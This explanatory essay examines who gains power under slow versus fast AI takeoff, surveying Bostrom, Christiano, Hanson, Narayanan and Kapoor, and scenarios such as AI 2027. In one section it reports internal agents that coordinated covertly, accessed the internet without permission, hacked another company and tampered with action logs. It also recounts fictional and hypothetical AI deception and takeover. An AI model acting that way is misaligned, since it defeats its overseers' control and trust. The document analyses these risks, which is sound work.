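# Who gains power under slow and fast AI takeoff

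## What takeoff speed means and whose power is at stake

An AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. The idea goes back at least to the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine cleverer than any person could design still better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. People now use that phrase for a sharp acceleration of AI progress caused by AI doing AI research. A takeoff may or may not include such an explosion, and it might last days or decades.

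The length of a takeoff matters for power because most checks on powerful people and organisations take time. Rivals have to notice what a competitor has built and copy it, legislatures have to pass laws, and workers have to organise. Many writers therefore expect a fast takeoff to favour whoever is ahead when it begins, and a slow one to leave several rivals still competing. Others think most people lose influence once machines can replace them, whether takeoff is fast or slow.

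### Two measures of speed

The older measure, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, is the time from human-level AI to superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people in virtually every field. A slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. The reading-group summary *Superintelligence 6* explains that Bostrom also marks points along the way. At the "crossover", the AI itself starts to drive most of its further improvement. Later, a single system becomes as capable as all of human civilisation.

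A coarser split is enough for questions about power. A fast takeoff takes days to about a year, and a slow one takes years to decades. Bostrom's moderate range overlaps both.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed the other measure, which is based on economic growth, in 2018. As quoted by AI Impacts, a forecasting research project, his definition is that takeoff is slow if world output doubles within some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. An eight-year doubling should likewise come before a two-year one. This is "slow" only by comparison, since doubling in four years means growth of about 19 percent a year, while the world economy normally grows around 3 percent. Christiano expected a slow takeoff, but *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an account of his debate with the fast-takeoff theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, reports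 that he gave a fast one about a one-in-three chance.

The two measures can give different answers about the same events. Suppose AI makes up a thousandth of the world economy and grows tenfold every year while everything else stands still. After two years, it has added only about a tenth to world output. The first one-year doubling of world output begins soon afterwards, and no four-year doubling has come before it. Under Christiano's test, this takeoff is fast, although the AI sector grew at the same rate throughout. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* points out that AI can develop gradually and still have little effect on total GDP until shortly before it dominates.

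The word "slow" can also mislead. Many people in this debate use it to mean smooth, with no sudden jumps, but a smooth takeoff can take less calendar time than a jumpy one, as *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* points out. For example, the researcher Tom Davidson's 2023 model predicted a continuous climb, according to *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*. AI would take about three years to go from doing 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to doing all of them, and significantly superhuman AI would follow within another year.

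### Progress in the lab and progress in the world

Much of the confusion comes from treating capability takeoff and diffusion as one process. Capability takeoff is how quickly the best AI systems improve, whether or not their makers release them. Diffusion is the spread of the technology from its makers to other firms, countries and users.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND Corporation study, describes three stages in the spread of a capability. At first it exists, probably only inside the company that built it. Firms then put it into products and workflows. Only after that does it measurably change productivity, jobs or national security. Productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories adopted electricity. Software can spread much faster, and ChatGPT had 100 million users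 within two months of its launch, but signing up for a chatbot takes far less work than rebuilding a factory around electric power.

Either process can be fast while the other is slow. People outside the labs would see something different in each case:

| | Fast diffusion | Slow diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| Fast capability takeoff | Products, jobs and security change drastically within months, in plain view, with little time to respond. | Products and growth figures look fairly normal while labs hold far stronger systems. |
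| Slow capability takeoff | Modest systems reach most workplaces quickly, and the economy changes a great deal without any dramatic leap in AI. | AI improves steadily, firms run many trials, and the large effects take decades, as they did with electricity. |

Fast progress in the labs combined with slow diffusion matters most for power. Sarma and colleagues observe that outsiders would then see little of what AI could do until the labs decided to deploy it. This combination is technically plausible. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that AI can speed up AI research with only "narrow" capabilities, the ones useful for finding better algorithms. The "broad" capabilities that raise output in the rest of the economy could lag well behind. Research on algorithms suits AI because a program can check many of the results quickly, which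 is not true of running a hospital.

Some of this is already happening out of public sight. Chan, Winter and colleagues note in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) that companies use their research systems internally first, and that existing reporting rules cover this use poorly. Most of what the public knows comes from the companies themselves. Anthropic, for instance, reports that the share of its research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 to 26 percent between March and August 2026.

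A takeoff can also change speed partway. Issawiki's *Soft-hard takeoff* describes one that is gradual until AI nears human-level general intelligence, then crosses some threshold and speeds up. The page quotes the engineer Eric Drexler, who thinks any fast takeoff would probably begin in a world already far along a slow one. Before any superhuman AI arrived, existing AI might already be strong enough to determine who wins conflicts between the people using it.

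### How fast AI is speeding itself up

The length of tasks that AI systems can complete, measured by how long a human expert would need, used to double about every seven months. Chan and colleagues write that it has doubled about every three months since 2024. If that continues, AI will be able to handle projects that would take a human expert several months by mid-2028.

Whether progress will keep accelerating depends on a feedback loop. AI does research that makes AI training more efficient, which produces better AI that can do more research. But new ideas get harder to find once researchers have used up the easy ones, which slows progress.

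Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI can keep it going with no growth in human researchers or computing power. Their condition multiplies three quantities, each giving the percentage by which one thing rises when another rises by one percent:

*return to research × response of research effort to AI capability × response of capability to better algorithms > 1*

They put the first at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. For the third they use 6.5, taken from the past relationship between computing power and scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one scale. Nobody has good data on the second, so they solve for the lowest value at which the acceleration sustains itself. That value is 1 divided by 6.5, or about 0.15, which means that one more point on the index must raise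 research productivity by at least 15 percent. A point is a small step, the difference between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8.

Their estimate of how much each point has raised productivity so far is very rough. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies had not shown that AI made engineers any faster. In a more recent survey, Anthropic's engineers said Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 percent per point, compounded.

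The 9 percent estimate may well be too high, because Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure very likely overstates the gain. Programmers have misjudged AI's effect on their own speed before. In a randomised trial of early-2025 tools that Sarma and colleagues cite, experienced developers worked 19 percent slower with AI but believed they had worked 20 percent faster. But 9 percent is also an average over a period in which the value of each point was probably rising. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, each would have been worth about 19 percent, which is above the threshold.

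The 15 percent threshold is no more certain. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate by Anson Ho of the research group Epoch AI that algorithms improve tenfold a year. Using that rate in the formula instead of threefold, with everything else unchanged, lowers the threshold to about 7 percent, below the 9 percent figure. But research effort has probably grown faster too, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power going to internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

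Chan and colleagues, who include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, ask what would happen once AI did all the research. The research workforce would then grow in step with the quality of the software. The outcome would depend on the "returns to research effort", *r*, which is roughly the number of times software quality doubles for each doubling of research effort. Progress slows if *r* is below 1, holds steady at 1, and speeds up above 1, with each doubling arriving sooner than the last.

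The values come from a study by Ho and Parker Whitfill, whose central estimates for three subfields of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9. On average across the subfields, each doubling takes 76 percent as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months. Progress would then be more than ten times faster than today.

That startling number assumes full automation, which has not happened. It also depends on *r*, and the 90 percent intervals for two of the three estimates of *r* extend below 1, one to 0.38. The first factor in Cunningham's formula is essentially the same quantity as *r*, though it counts computing power as well as labour among the inputs. If that factor were 1, progress after full automation would be steady rather than accelerating.

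Chan and colleagues acknowledge that their calculation also leaves out bottlenecks. Researchers need computing power to test ideas. If experiments must grow along with the largest training runs, the limited data available suggest that better software alone could not produce an explosion. A training run can also take three months or more, regardless of how many researchers there are. The estimates of *r* come from years when computing power was growing quickly, so they may be too high because they count some gains from more chips as gains from software. They also mostly ignore improvements that developers make after the initial training, which biases them downward.

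So these numbers fit a takeoff of a year or two as well as one of a decade or more. Both calculations also concern capability, so even a precise answer would leave open how soon anyone outside the labs could use the results.

### Actors, kinds of power and possible outcomes

Frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable models, have those models first and choose when to release them. States have armies, courts and tax authorities, and every lab operates on some state's territory. Incumbents, the firms and institutions that were strong before the takeoff, have much of what an invention needs to earn money, such as factories, customers, licences and data. Owners of capital hold the shares, land and machines. Whether they gain at workers' expense depends partly on how easily machines replace labour, which economists measure as the elasticity of substitution. Individuals have their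 work, their votes and their willingness to do what others ask. These groups overlap, since a pension saver owns a little capital and a large incumbent may own part of a lab.

Power also comes in different kinds. Coercive power is the ability to force people to comply, with soldiers and police or by disabling their computer networks. Economic power is control over money and other things people depend on. Political power is the ability to make binding rules or to influence those who make them. Bargaining power comes from being needed by others. A nurse can strike, an engineer can resign, and a soldier can refuse to fire on a crowd. Chan and colleagues warn that automating key state functions could reduce how much human cooperation someone needs to seize or consolidate power.

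An actor can gain one kind of power while losing another. A lab might become very rich and still have to obey a government that can shut off its electricity. Workers might keep the vote long after striking has stopped giving them any leverage.

Power concentration means that a small group decides economic and political matters and others cannot effectively check it. In a single-actor outcome, one lab, government or alliance (or an AI system that has escaped human control) can overrule everybody else. In a many-actor outcome, several actors keep enough strength to resist one another. Even then, a dozen states and companies could balance each other while ordinary people had no say.

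Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as a technological or other advantage large enough to let a single actor dominate the world. RAND uses a related term, decisive economic advantage, for an economic lead that reinforces itself until the follower can no longer catch up. The wiki entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that Bostrom's concept depends on circumstances, since a technology sufficient to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today.

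The gap between the leader and the runner-up is therefore what matters. In Issawiki's reconstruction, Christiano argues against a single-actor outcome on the grounds that runners-up with AI nearly as good as the leader's could fight back fairly effectively and would soon reach the leader's current level. This argument is strongest when a short lead in time means a small lead in ability. If progress ran ten times faster, a follower six months behind would lack progress that takes five years at today's pace.

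## The view that a fast takeoff gives power to whoever leads

The argument for this view compares how long the takeoff lasts with the size of the lead, meaning the time a follower needs to reach the leader's present capability. Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence* that if the takeoff is shorter than the lead, one project will finish it before any other has started, and that if the takeoff is much longer than the lead, several projects will go through it at the same time.

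Bostrom looked at six technologies over which the United States and the Soviet Union competed to see how long leads usually are. The Soviet Union tested a fission bomb 49 months after the United States did. By his rough figures, the gap was 36 months for the fusion bomb, 4 for satellites, 1 for human spaceflight, 4 for intercontinental missiles and 60 for missiles carrying several independently aimed warheads. Spying and published research helped the country that was behind in many of these races. But Bostrom doubts that gaps can disappear entirely, because some projects have better staff or better luck, and a team that watches a rival's method succeed may still need many months to switch to it.

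A takeoff of hours, days or weeks would be shorter than nearly any gap on Bostrom's list, so he thinks it very unlikely that two projects would go through one at the same time. The argument is weaker for a takeoff that lasts most of a year. Three of his six gaps were four months or less, and a rival that close would be well into its own takeoff before the leader finished.

Even if the takeoff lasts longer than the lead, the leader might win. Bostrom imagines a takeoff of one year and a lead of six months. The leader needs nine months to get from human-level AI to the crossover, where the AI starts to drive most of its own improvement, and only three more to reach strong superintelligence. By then the follower is six months into its own takeoff and still three months short of the crossover. Bostrom compares the two projects to cyclists on a steep hill, where the gap widens once the first rider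 is over the top and accelerating down the other side.

### What a short lead is worth

Suppose the leader's capability doubles every *d* months, and the follower reaches each level *L* months later. The leader is then 2^(*L*/*d*) times as capable as the follower.

| Lead | Capability doubles yearly | Doubles every three months | Doubles monthly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 1.03 times | 1.1 times | 1.4 times |
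| Three months | 1.19 times | 2 times | 8 times |
| Six months | 1.4 times | 4 times | 64 times |

A three-month lead hardly matters in the first column but could matter enormously in the last. The factor by which the leader is ahead stays constant while the doubling time is fixed, and it grows only if the doubling time gets shorter.

In an illustrative path from Chan and colleagues, each doubling of software quality takes 76 percent as long as the one before. The first takes 4.5 months, so a three-month lead at the start makes the leader's software about 1.6 times as good as a follower's. After nine doublings, about 17 months later, the same lead makes it about 14 times as good.

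All of this assumes that the follower repeats the leader's path at the leader's pace. A follower can skip part of the path by stealing a model or hiring the engineers who built it. It can also progress more slowly than the leader did if it falls so far behind that it no longer understands what the leader is doing and cannot copy it. Bostrom compares this to a cyclist who drops too far behind another rider to be sheltered from the wind.

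A project with eight times as many effective researchers as its rival does not automatically have eight times as much money or military strength, so the claim that a lead in capability brings power needs a separate argument.

### How better AI becomes power

The most direct link is labour. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI reaches expert level, one frontier lab's existing computers could do the work of at least millions of top researchers. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about ten trillion tokens, the fragments of text that language models produce, each day. On a set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which Chan and colleagues count as one researcher's working day. Dividing ten trillion by 500,000 gives 20 million researchers. Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error either way, which gives a range of 2 million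 to 200 million.

This estimate assumes that expert-level AI would cost no more to run than today's systems. It also counts all of OpenAI's computing power for running models, and a lab that used all of it for research would have none left for paying customers. Many of the AI researchers would also duplicate one another's work. But even one percent of the central estimate would be 200,000 AI researchers, while frontier labs employ only thousands of human ones.

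Large projects have always required many people to cooperate. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* cites the Manhattan Project, which employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon, which needs 1.5 million to operate. Leaders have to persuade their workers that the project is good, or at least acceptable. With an AI workforce they could skip that step, and those with the best AI would gain the most.

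Speed also weakens the people who are supposed to hold the leader in check. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI will probably drive a century of technological progress in under a decade, while human thought and institutional schedules stay about as slow as they are now. In the paper's illustration, if the events of the last hundred years were compressed into ten, the Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. The American drug regulator has to announce its advisory meetings at least 15 days ahead, and at ten times the present pace, five months' worth of progress would happen in that time.

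The leader's own executives would also think at human speed. They would gain on regulators and rivals only to the extent that they let AI make decisions for them, or had AI prepare decisions so well that they could approve them quickly.

Secrecy increases the leader's advantage. Axios reported in November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI both hold models far more powerful than the ones they sell. A rival cannot easily copy a system it has never seen, and a government cannot prepare its networks for attacks it does not know are possible. Secrets about software can last for years even without AI to guard them. British intelligence cryptographers knew two central ideas of modern encryption by the early 1970s, and academics did not rediscover them until 1976 and 1978. Bostrom adds that an AI workforce would have no disgruntled employees for competitors to hire or bribe. Today's labs have human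 staff who talk to reporters, which limits how much they can hide.

Chan and colleagues argue that states, firms and the arms of a government can restrain one another only as long as none is far better than the rest at planning and acting. They describe how a state could turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, perhaps in cyberspace, and how people with secret access to frontier systems could use them to persuade key decision-makers. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, that only nuclear weapons might compare with the military advantage from superintelligence. Pruet, Makanju and other OpenAI staff use milder language in *AI and International Security* (2026). They expect AI to reshape the balance of power among nations through its effects on military force, national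 resources and how well states understand what is happening around them.

A leader could use these advantages without waging open war. In *Superintelligence 7*, an online discussion of Bostrom's chapter led by KatjaGrace (2014), one participant proposed the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires as precedents, since a few hundred men had brought down states of millions. Others objected that epidemics and many local allies had also helped the Spaniards. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, thought the allies made the comparison better, because an AI takeover might also look like a war between human factions, with the AI advising one of them and somehow in charge when it ended.

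### Would a leader use its advantage?

A leader may have the means to dominate and choose not to. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949. Bertrand Russell and John von Neumann argued for threatening or launching a first strike before the Soviet Union could build a bomb. The American government instead proposed in 1946 to hand nuclear technology to an international agency, and Stalin refused. One participant in KatjaGrace's discussion doubts that a strike would have worked. They argue that losing a few cities would not have crippled the Soviet Union, since it had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942.

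Bostrom gives several reasons why people hold back from seizing power. A state will not usually risk all its territory for a small chance of multiplying it. Conspirators also have to fear one another. If sixty members of a group of a hundred shut out the other forty, thirty-five of the sixty can then shut out the remaining twenty-five. And conquest by nuclear war would have been monstrously destructive.

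He expects the drawbacks to matter less as the technological gap grows. A country that could disarm every other country without killing anyone would be far more tempted than the United States was in 1945. That seems right, but such a capability would be extraordinary. A leader that was only several times better at research, with a few months' lead, would be closer to the American position and might well make the same decision.

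### When chips and factories speed up too

Who gains power also depends on which parts of AI development accelerate. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill of the research organisation Forethought, distinguishes three feedback loops: AI can improve AI software, improve chip technology so that each new chip does more, and expand chip production by building and running more factories.

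If only the software loop is running, they expect power to concentrate by default in one company or country. A lab can install better software on chips it already owns, so it needs little from anyone else while the improvement lasts. The loop is also quick because, as Chan and colleagues point out, a better model can be used to develop its successor almost at once, whereas new hardware usually requires years of manufacturing and construction.

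If chip technology improves as well, the leading lab depends on the companies that design chips and chipmaking machines. Those companies can ask for a share of the gains or supply the lab's rivals. When all three loops run together, which the Forethought paper calls a full-stack intelligence explosion, progress also requires mines, power stations, factories and a great many robots or workers. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill expect this to spread power across many countries and industries. Such an explosion would start more gradually than one in software alone, though it could eventually become very fast.

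However, a wide supply chain does not guarantee that power will be evenly distributed. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage* suggests that later intelligence explosions are more likely to be driven mainly by chip production, and that China may be better than the United States at expanding industry quickly. The advantage would then pass from the lab with the best algorithms to the country that can build fastest. A leading lab might also use an early software explosion to gain a strong position in chips and robotics before other firms understood what was coming.

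The argument for a single winner is mostly about software, and it is strongest if software can improve a great deal before the leader needs more hardware from others.

### The scenario in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo published with Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean in April 2025, is the best-known story of this kind. Vice President JD Vance read it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). In the story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain uses each generation of its AI to build the next and keeps the strongest versions to itself. Chinese agents steal one of the models, and the leading Chinese project stays about two months behind.

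In the AI 2027 scenario, OpenBrain's AI makes roughly a year of algorithmic progress every week by the autumn of 2027, so two months bring more than eight years of progress. The company and the American government must then decide whether to continue with an AI they have reason to distrust.

The story has two endings. In one, they continue, and the AI deceives them and eventually kills humanity. In the other, they stop and replace the AI with a system they can control, and a small committee of officials and company leaders ends up with enormous power over everyone else.

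80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, describes a slower scenario in which rivals stay closer to the leader. The fictional leader, Apex AI, starts an intelligence explosion in 2029, and competitors start their own within months. Apex still gets three of the nine seats on the government's council for running American AI, and it supplies the council's security systems and AI advisers. By 2035 its systems draft most of the council's proposals. The people who run Apex could openly seize control together with the executives of a second company, but they don't need to.

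Both stories are fictional, so neither is evidence that events would go this way, but they lay out the argument so that readers can check it step by step. The Apex story also shows how a leader can turn its lead into something more durable, such as a seat on a council or a contract that nobody dares to cancel, before the lead closes.

### Laboratories, armies and other physical limits

Faster thinking does not speed up everything else. *Superintelligence 6* includes an objection from the technology writer Kevin Kelly that slow physical processes would hold back even a very intelligent machine. Chan and colleagues similarly concede that superhuman AI might not speed up technology much if scientists still have to run experiments, build supply chains for specialised materials and comply with regulations.

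Defenders of the view can answer that some routes to power involve few slow steps. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts the greatest acceleration in fields that advance through reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics and computer science, and less where experiments are slow or expensive, as in drug development. Breaking into computer networks and writing persuasive messages belong mostly to the first group, so a leader could try both long before it had built any new weapons.

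In the discussion of Bostrom's chapter, Christiano points out that armies and police forces remain physical and belong to people outside the leading AI team. If a team with a billion-dollar budget became 10,000 times more productive, it would still account for only a modest share of world output, and at 1,000 times it would be smaller than the world's militaries. He thinks a government would be more likely to seize a dominant firm's assets than the firm would be to start stealing the world's. Today's labs have budgets far larger than a billion dollars, so they would need a smaller multiple, but their data centres are still on some state's territory.

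Another participant replies that a project need not out-produce the world if it has enough control over a few crucial things, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere. Christiano allows for one exception. If the world suddenly discovered that AI research was worth more than almost anything else, a company with 0.01 percent of the world's resources could end up with 90 percent. He thinks this is unlikely, and that clear communication beforehand would make it even less likely, because investors and governments would already have put a high price on what the company owned.

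He agrees with Bostrom that very fast changes in capability could bring a decisive strategic advantage, especially if they surprised most of the world. The objection that a state could stop a lab by force, since it can shut down a data centre in an afternoon, therefore depends on the government knowing what the lab has.

### Superhuman at some things only

AI may become superhuman in a few fields, such as cyber operations and mathematics, long before it is superhuman in general. Chan and colleagues think this would give society more time to respond. In digital fields, AI could also speed up defence. If one system finds security holes quickly, another can find and repair them quickly, although organisations may be slow to install the repairs.

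Biology looks worse for defenders. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but viruses spread by themselves, while people have to manufacture vaccines and give them to one patient at a time. An actor with a narrow advantage could therefore do great damage, but this would not be enough to let it rule. For example, being able to disable a country's power grid does not enable an actor to collect taxes there.

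The best reply is that one of the narrow fields is AI research itself. Bostrom argues that a system good enough at improving intelligence can indirectly gain any other intellectual skill, because it can build the parts it lacks. An AI that knew nothing about politics could help produce one that understood it. This argument is more convincing if skills outside programming and mathematics can also be learned from quick, cheap feedback. Chan and colleagues leave that open, but note that biology may need slower and more expensive real-world tests.

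### A follower only weeks behind

This argument assumes that one project can get far ahead of the others. *Superintelligence 6* also reports the doubts of the economist Robin Hanson, who finds it hard to believe that a single project could quickly match the capacity of the rest of the world. KatjaGrace argues that before the crossover, most of the improvement in the leading AI comes from people outside the project, which suggests that the outsiders are improving at a similar rate.

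A leader two weeks ahead of a follower would be only about 1.4 times as capable, even if capability doubled every month. That does not seem like enough to dominate the world. Bostrom would reply that the doublings keep getting shorter. If capability came to double every two days, a two-week lead would make the leader 128 times as capable.

But a leader that is two weeks ahead would have to disable its rivals' computers or weapons before they reached the same capability, using methods it had never tried on a real opponent. Chan and colleagues also warn that the mere prospect of a decisive lead could push other states to threaten or take action before anyone has one. A very short lead may give a country a reason to attack its rival's data centres without giving anyone a realistic chance of dominance.

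Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that AI models that anyone can download trail the best closed models by about four months. A four-month lead amounts to a factor of 1.26 with yearly doublings and 16 with monthly doublings. The leader's closed rivals may be much closer behind, and unreleased models may be further ahead than any public comparison can show.

### When the leader cannot control its own AI

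A lab that wins the race might still not hold power if its AI does not do what the lab wants. In 2026 OpenAI ran about 1,200 internal agents on cybersecurity tests, each supposedly isolated from the rest. Chan and colleagues recount that the agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and hacked into Hugging Face, another AI company, to obtain private information. They also tried to tamper with records of their actions. Far more capable agents might have remained outside OpenAI's control.

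Much of the argument about speed still holds under this objection, because an AI that escaped human control after a fast takeoff could itself become the world's one dominant actor. Bostrom thinks an AI would be more likely than a human group to press its advantage, since a single unified agent has no fellow conspirators to fear and may not share the human aversion to large gambles. But it no longer follows that the people in the lead would benefit, since winning the race could be as bad for them as losing it.

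A longer lead could help with this, because it gives the leader time to work on safety. Situational Awareness says that "Every month of lead will matter for safety too." But time spent on safety shortens the lead. If capability doubles monthly, a lab that is three months ahead is eight times as capable as its follower. If it stops for two months to test its systems while the follower keeps going, it is only twice as capable when it starts again.

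A leader that stops gives up much less if the follower stops too. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind *AI 2027*, proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040. Axios reports that the plan would slow research, force labs to be more open about their work and spread power across more companies and countries.

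## The view that a slow takeoff leaves power with many rivals

In a slow takeoff, a leader's rivals have time to copy it, its customers can look for other suppliers, and everyone it threatens can unite against it. The best-known defenders of this view disagree about how the process will unfold. Robin Hanson expects AI to improve through many small innovations in many places. Paul Christiano expects change to be very rapid but thinks several actors will go through it at nearly the same time. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect institutions to absorb AI over decades.

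### Thousands of small insights

Hanson made his case in 2008, in an exchange of blog posts with Yudkowsky collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). He imagined a company, UberTool, that builds tools for building better tools. It keeps the improvements to itself until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

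The nearest real case Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that people could use computers to make better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed the public the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up, and its inventions do not seem to have made it radically more productive, even at making tools. Hanson thinks this is because a good tool takes thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users, which a team working in secret does not have.

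Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's loop was too weak. He thought the important factor was how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work, and that an AI that redesigns AI would have a much tighter loop than a team with better computer screens. Hanson did not see why AI should gain more from past success than human teams with tools do. Anthropic's report that AI now completes about a quarter of its research and development with only high-level supervision favours Yudkowsky's view, since nothing Engelbart built did his team's research for it. But a frontier lab is much less isolated than UberTool, because it buys its chips from others and learns from its customers.

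Hanson also listed conditions that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead. The gap narrows if information leaks, if competitors share enough standards to use the leaks, and if they need inputs from one another, so that a winner's suppliers gain too. It widens if winning once makes it easier to win again, or if quality depends on a few crucial choices. He thinks one early form of life wiped out all the others, while farming and industry had far less lopsided results, mainly because information leaked much more.

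Frey (2025), in *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise*, reaches a similar conclusion from economic history. The Soviet Union put the first satellite and the first person into orbit but fell behind in computing, where its centrally run microelectronics city, Zelenograd, could not match Silicon Valley's many independent experiments. By 1980, Japan's carmakers were 17 percent more productive per worker than American ones, but about two-thirds of Japanese research went into improving processes, and the country stalled when the most important innovation shifted to software. In the United States, antitrust action against IBM and AT&T opened markets to new firms. Frey explains this history with economist Friedrich Hayek's argument that central planners can manage standard operations but lack the local knowledge they need when nobody knows which technology will work.

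If Frey is right, a government that merges its labs into one project may slow itself down, and a rival that lets many teams experiment could overtake it. However, Frey also doubted that making models larger would produce breakthroughs, and that doubt seems less justified now than in 2025. His historical evidence also concerns human researchers. A single lab with millions of AI researchers could try many approaches at once, although copies of the same model might all overlook the same idea.

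### Slightly weaker AI comes first

In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) observes that a slightly worse version of something is usually easier to make than the thing itself, so if many people are trying to build extremely capable AI, someone will build a slightly less capable one earlier. He argues that this weaker AI would already transform the world, with growth almost as fast and military capabilities almost as great as the stronger AI would bring.

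Suppose a lab trains a model that can break into most of today's computer networks. If nothing like it existed before, the lab could do enormous damage. In the slow takeoff Christiano describes, banks and armies have already spent months using a somewhat weaker model to find and fix their own security holes, and rival labs will soon have a model as good as the new one.

The argument therefore depends on how capable everyone else's AI is when the strongest AI arrives. Issawiki suggests that even Christiano would expect a single winner if a self-improving AI appeared in a world with no other capable AI. The page also says the first general AI might be far better than the narrow systems before it, not just slightly better. Kokotajlo adds that a project with more innovations should innovate faster, which would widen its lead.

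Hanson's position is also less gradual than it sounds. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes him as expecting that the world economy will probably go through a roughly decade-long transition sometime in the next few centuries. After that, it might double every few months, compared with every fifteen years now.

Christiano's argument is weaker if labs keep their best systems to themselves, as Anthropic and OpenAI now do. The two labs may still limit each other's power, but a bank or a small country that has only the public models is further behind than it realises.

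### Why institutions adopt AI slowly

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet. They distinguish inventing a method from using it in products and from its wider adoption, much as the RAND study does. Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, gives the example of training a better language model, building a legal research tool on it and persuading large numbers of law firms to use the tool. Because each step has its own speed limits, Narayanan and Kapoor expect the big economic effects to take decades. They also expect people and organisations to stay in control, with supervising AI a growing part of their work.

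Safety is one of the limits. Prospect explains that Narayanan and Kapoor studied hospital tools that predict conditions such as sepsis, and that these tools often fail in critical real-world use. Self-driving cars took longer than their makers expected because so many unusual situations come up on the road.

Narayanan and Kapoor's follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), argues that many such limits lie outside the AI, so an AI cannot remove them by improving its own design. Air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the obvious drawbacks. The guide also warns against confusing access to AI with use of it. Almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1 percent of users used them on a given day. The share of doctors asking a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11 percent in 2023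 to 12 percent in 2024.

The ChatGPT figure also shows that a barrier can fall quickly. Use of the thinking models rose sharply once GPT-5 began choosing them automatically, so part of the obstacle was a menu that OpenAI could change by itself. Malpractice law and hospital budgets are much harder to change. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes both that advanced AI would spread slowly and that its progress faces strict speed limits.

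These limits also matter less for power than for economic growth, because AI research inside a lab and attacks on foreign networks don't require hospitals or insurers to adopt AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor concede in the guide that they are more likely to be wrong if AI begins recursively improving itself. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, repeats the qualification but maintains that nothing a company achieves in its lab will suddenly put everyone out of work. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to stay widely available, but still think human and organisational change will set the pace. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials continue to take years. They want reforms to shorten the trials, but such reforms would also weaken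 the bottleneck their forecast relies on.

Kapoor and colleagues have also tested whether AI agents can do open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers firmly rejected the agents' papers. This result may be compatible with Anthropic's figures if the work AI does alone at Anthropic is mostly easy to check. Kapoor and colleagues agree that progress on that kind of work has been rapid.

### Who profits when an invention is easy to copy

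In a slow takeoff, the companies that make AI may not earn the most from it. The economist David Teece explained in 1986 why inventors often lose out. His classic example is the CAT scanner, which the British company EMI developed. EMI lost the market within a decade, and General Electric became the leader. Hospitals needed training, support and repairs along with the machine, and EMI was not set up to provide them.

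Teece's explanation depends on how easily others can copy the invention and who owns the complementary assets, meaning whatever else the invention needs to earn money. Ease of copying depends on patents, secrecy and how hard the invention is to work out. If copying is easy, several firms soon offer much the same product and its price falls. Most of the profit then goes to the owners of any complementary assets that are scarce and hard to build. Owning something ordinary, like office space, does not help much, because the inventor can rent it elsewhere.

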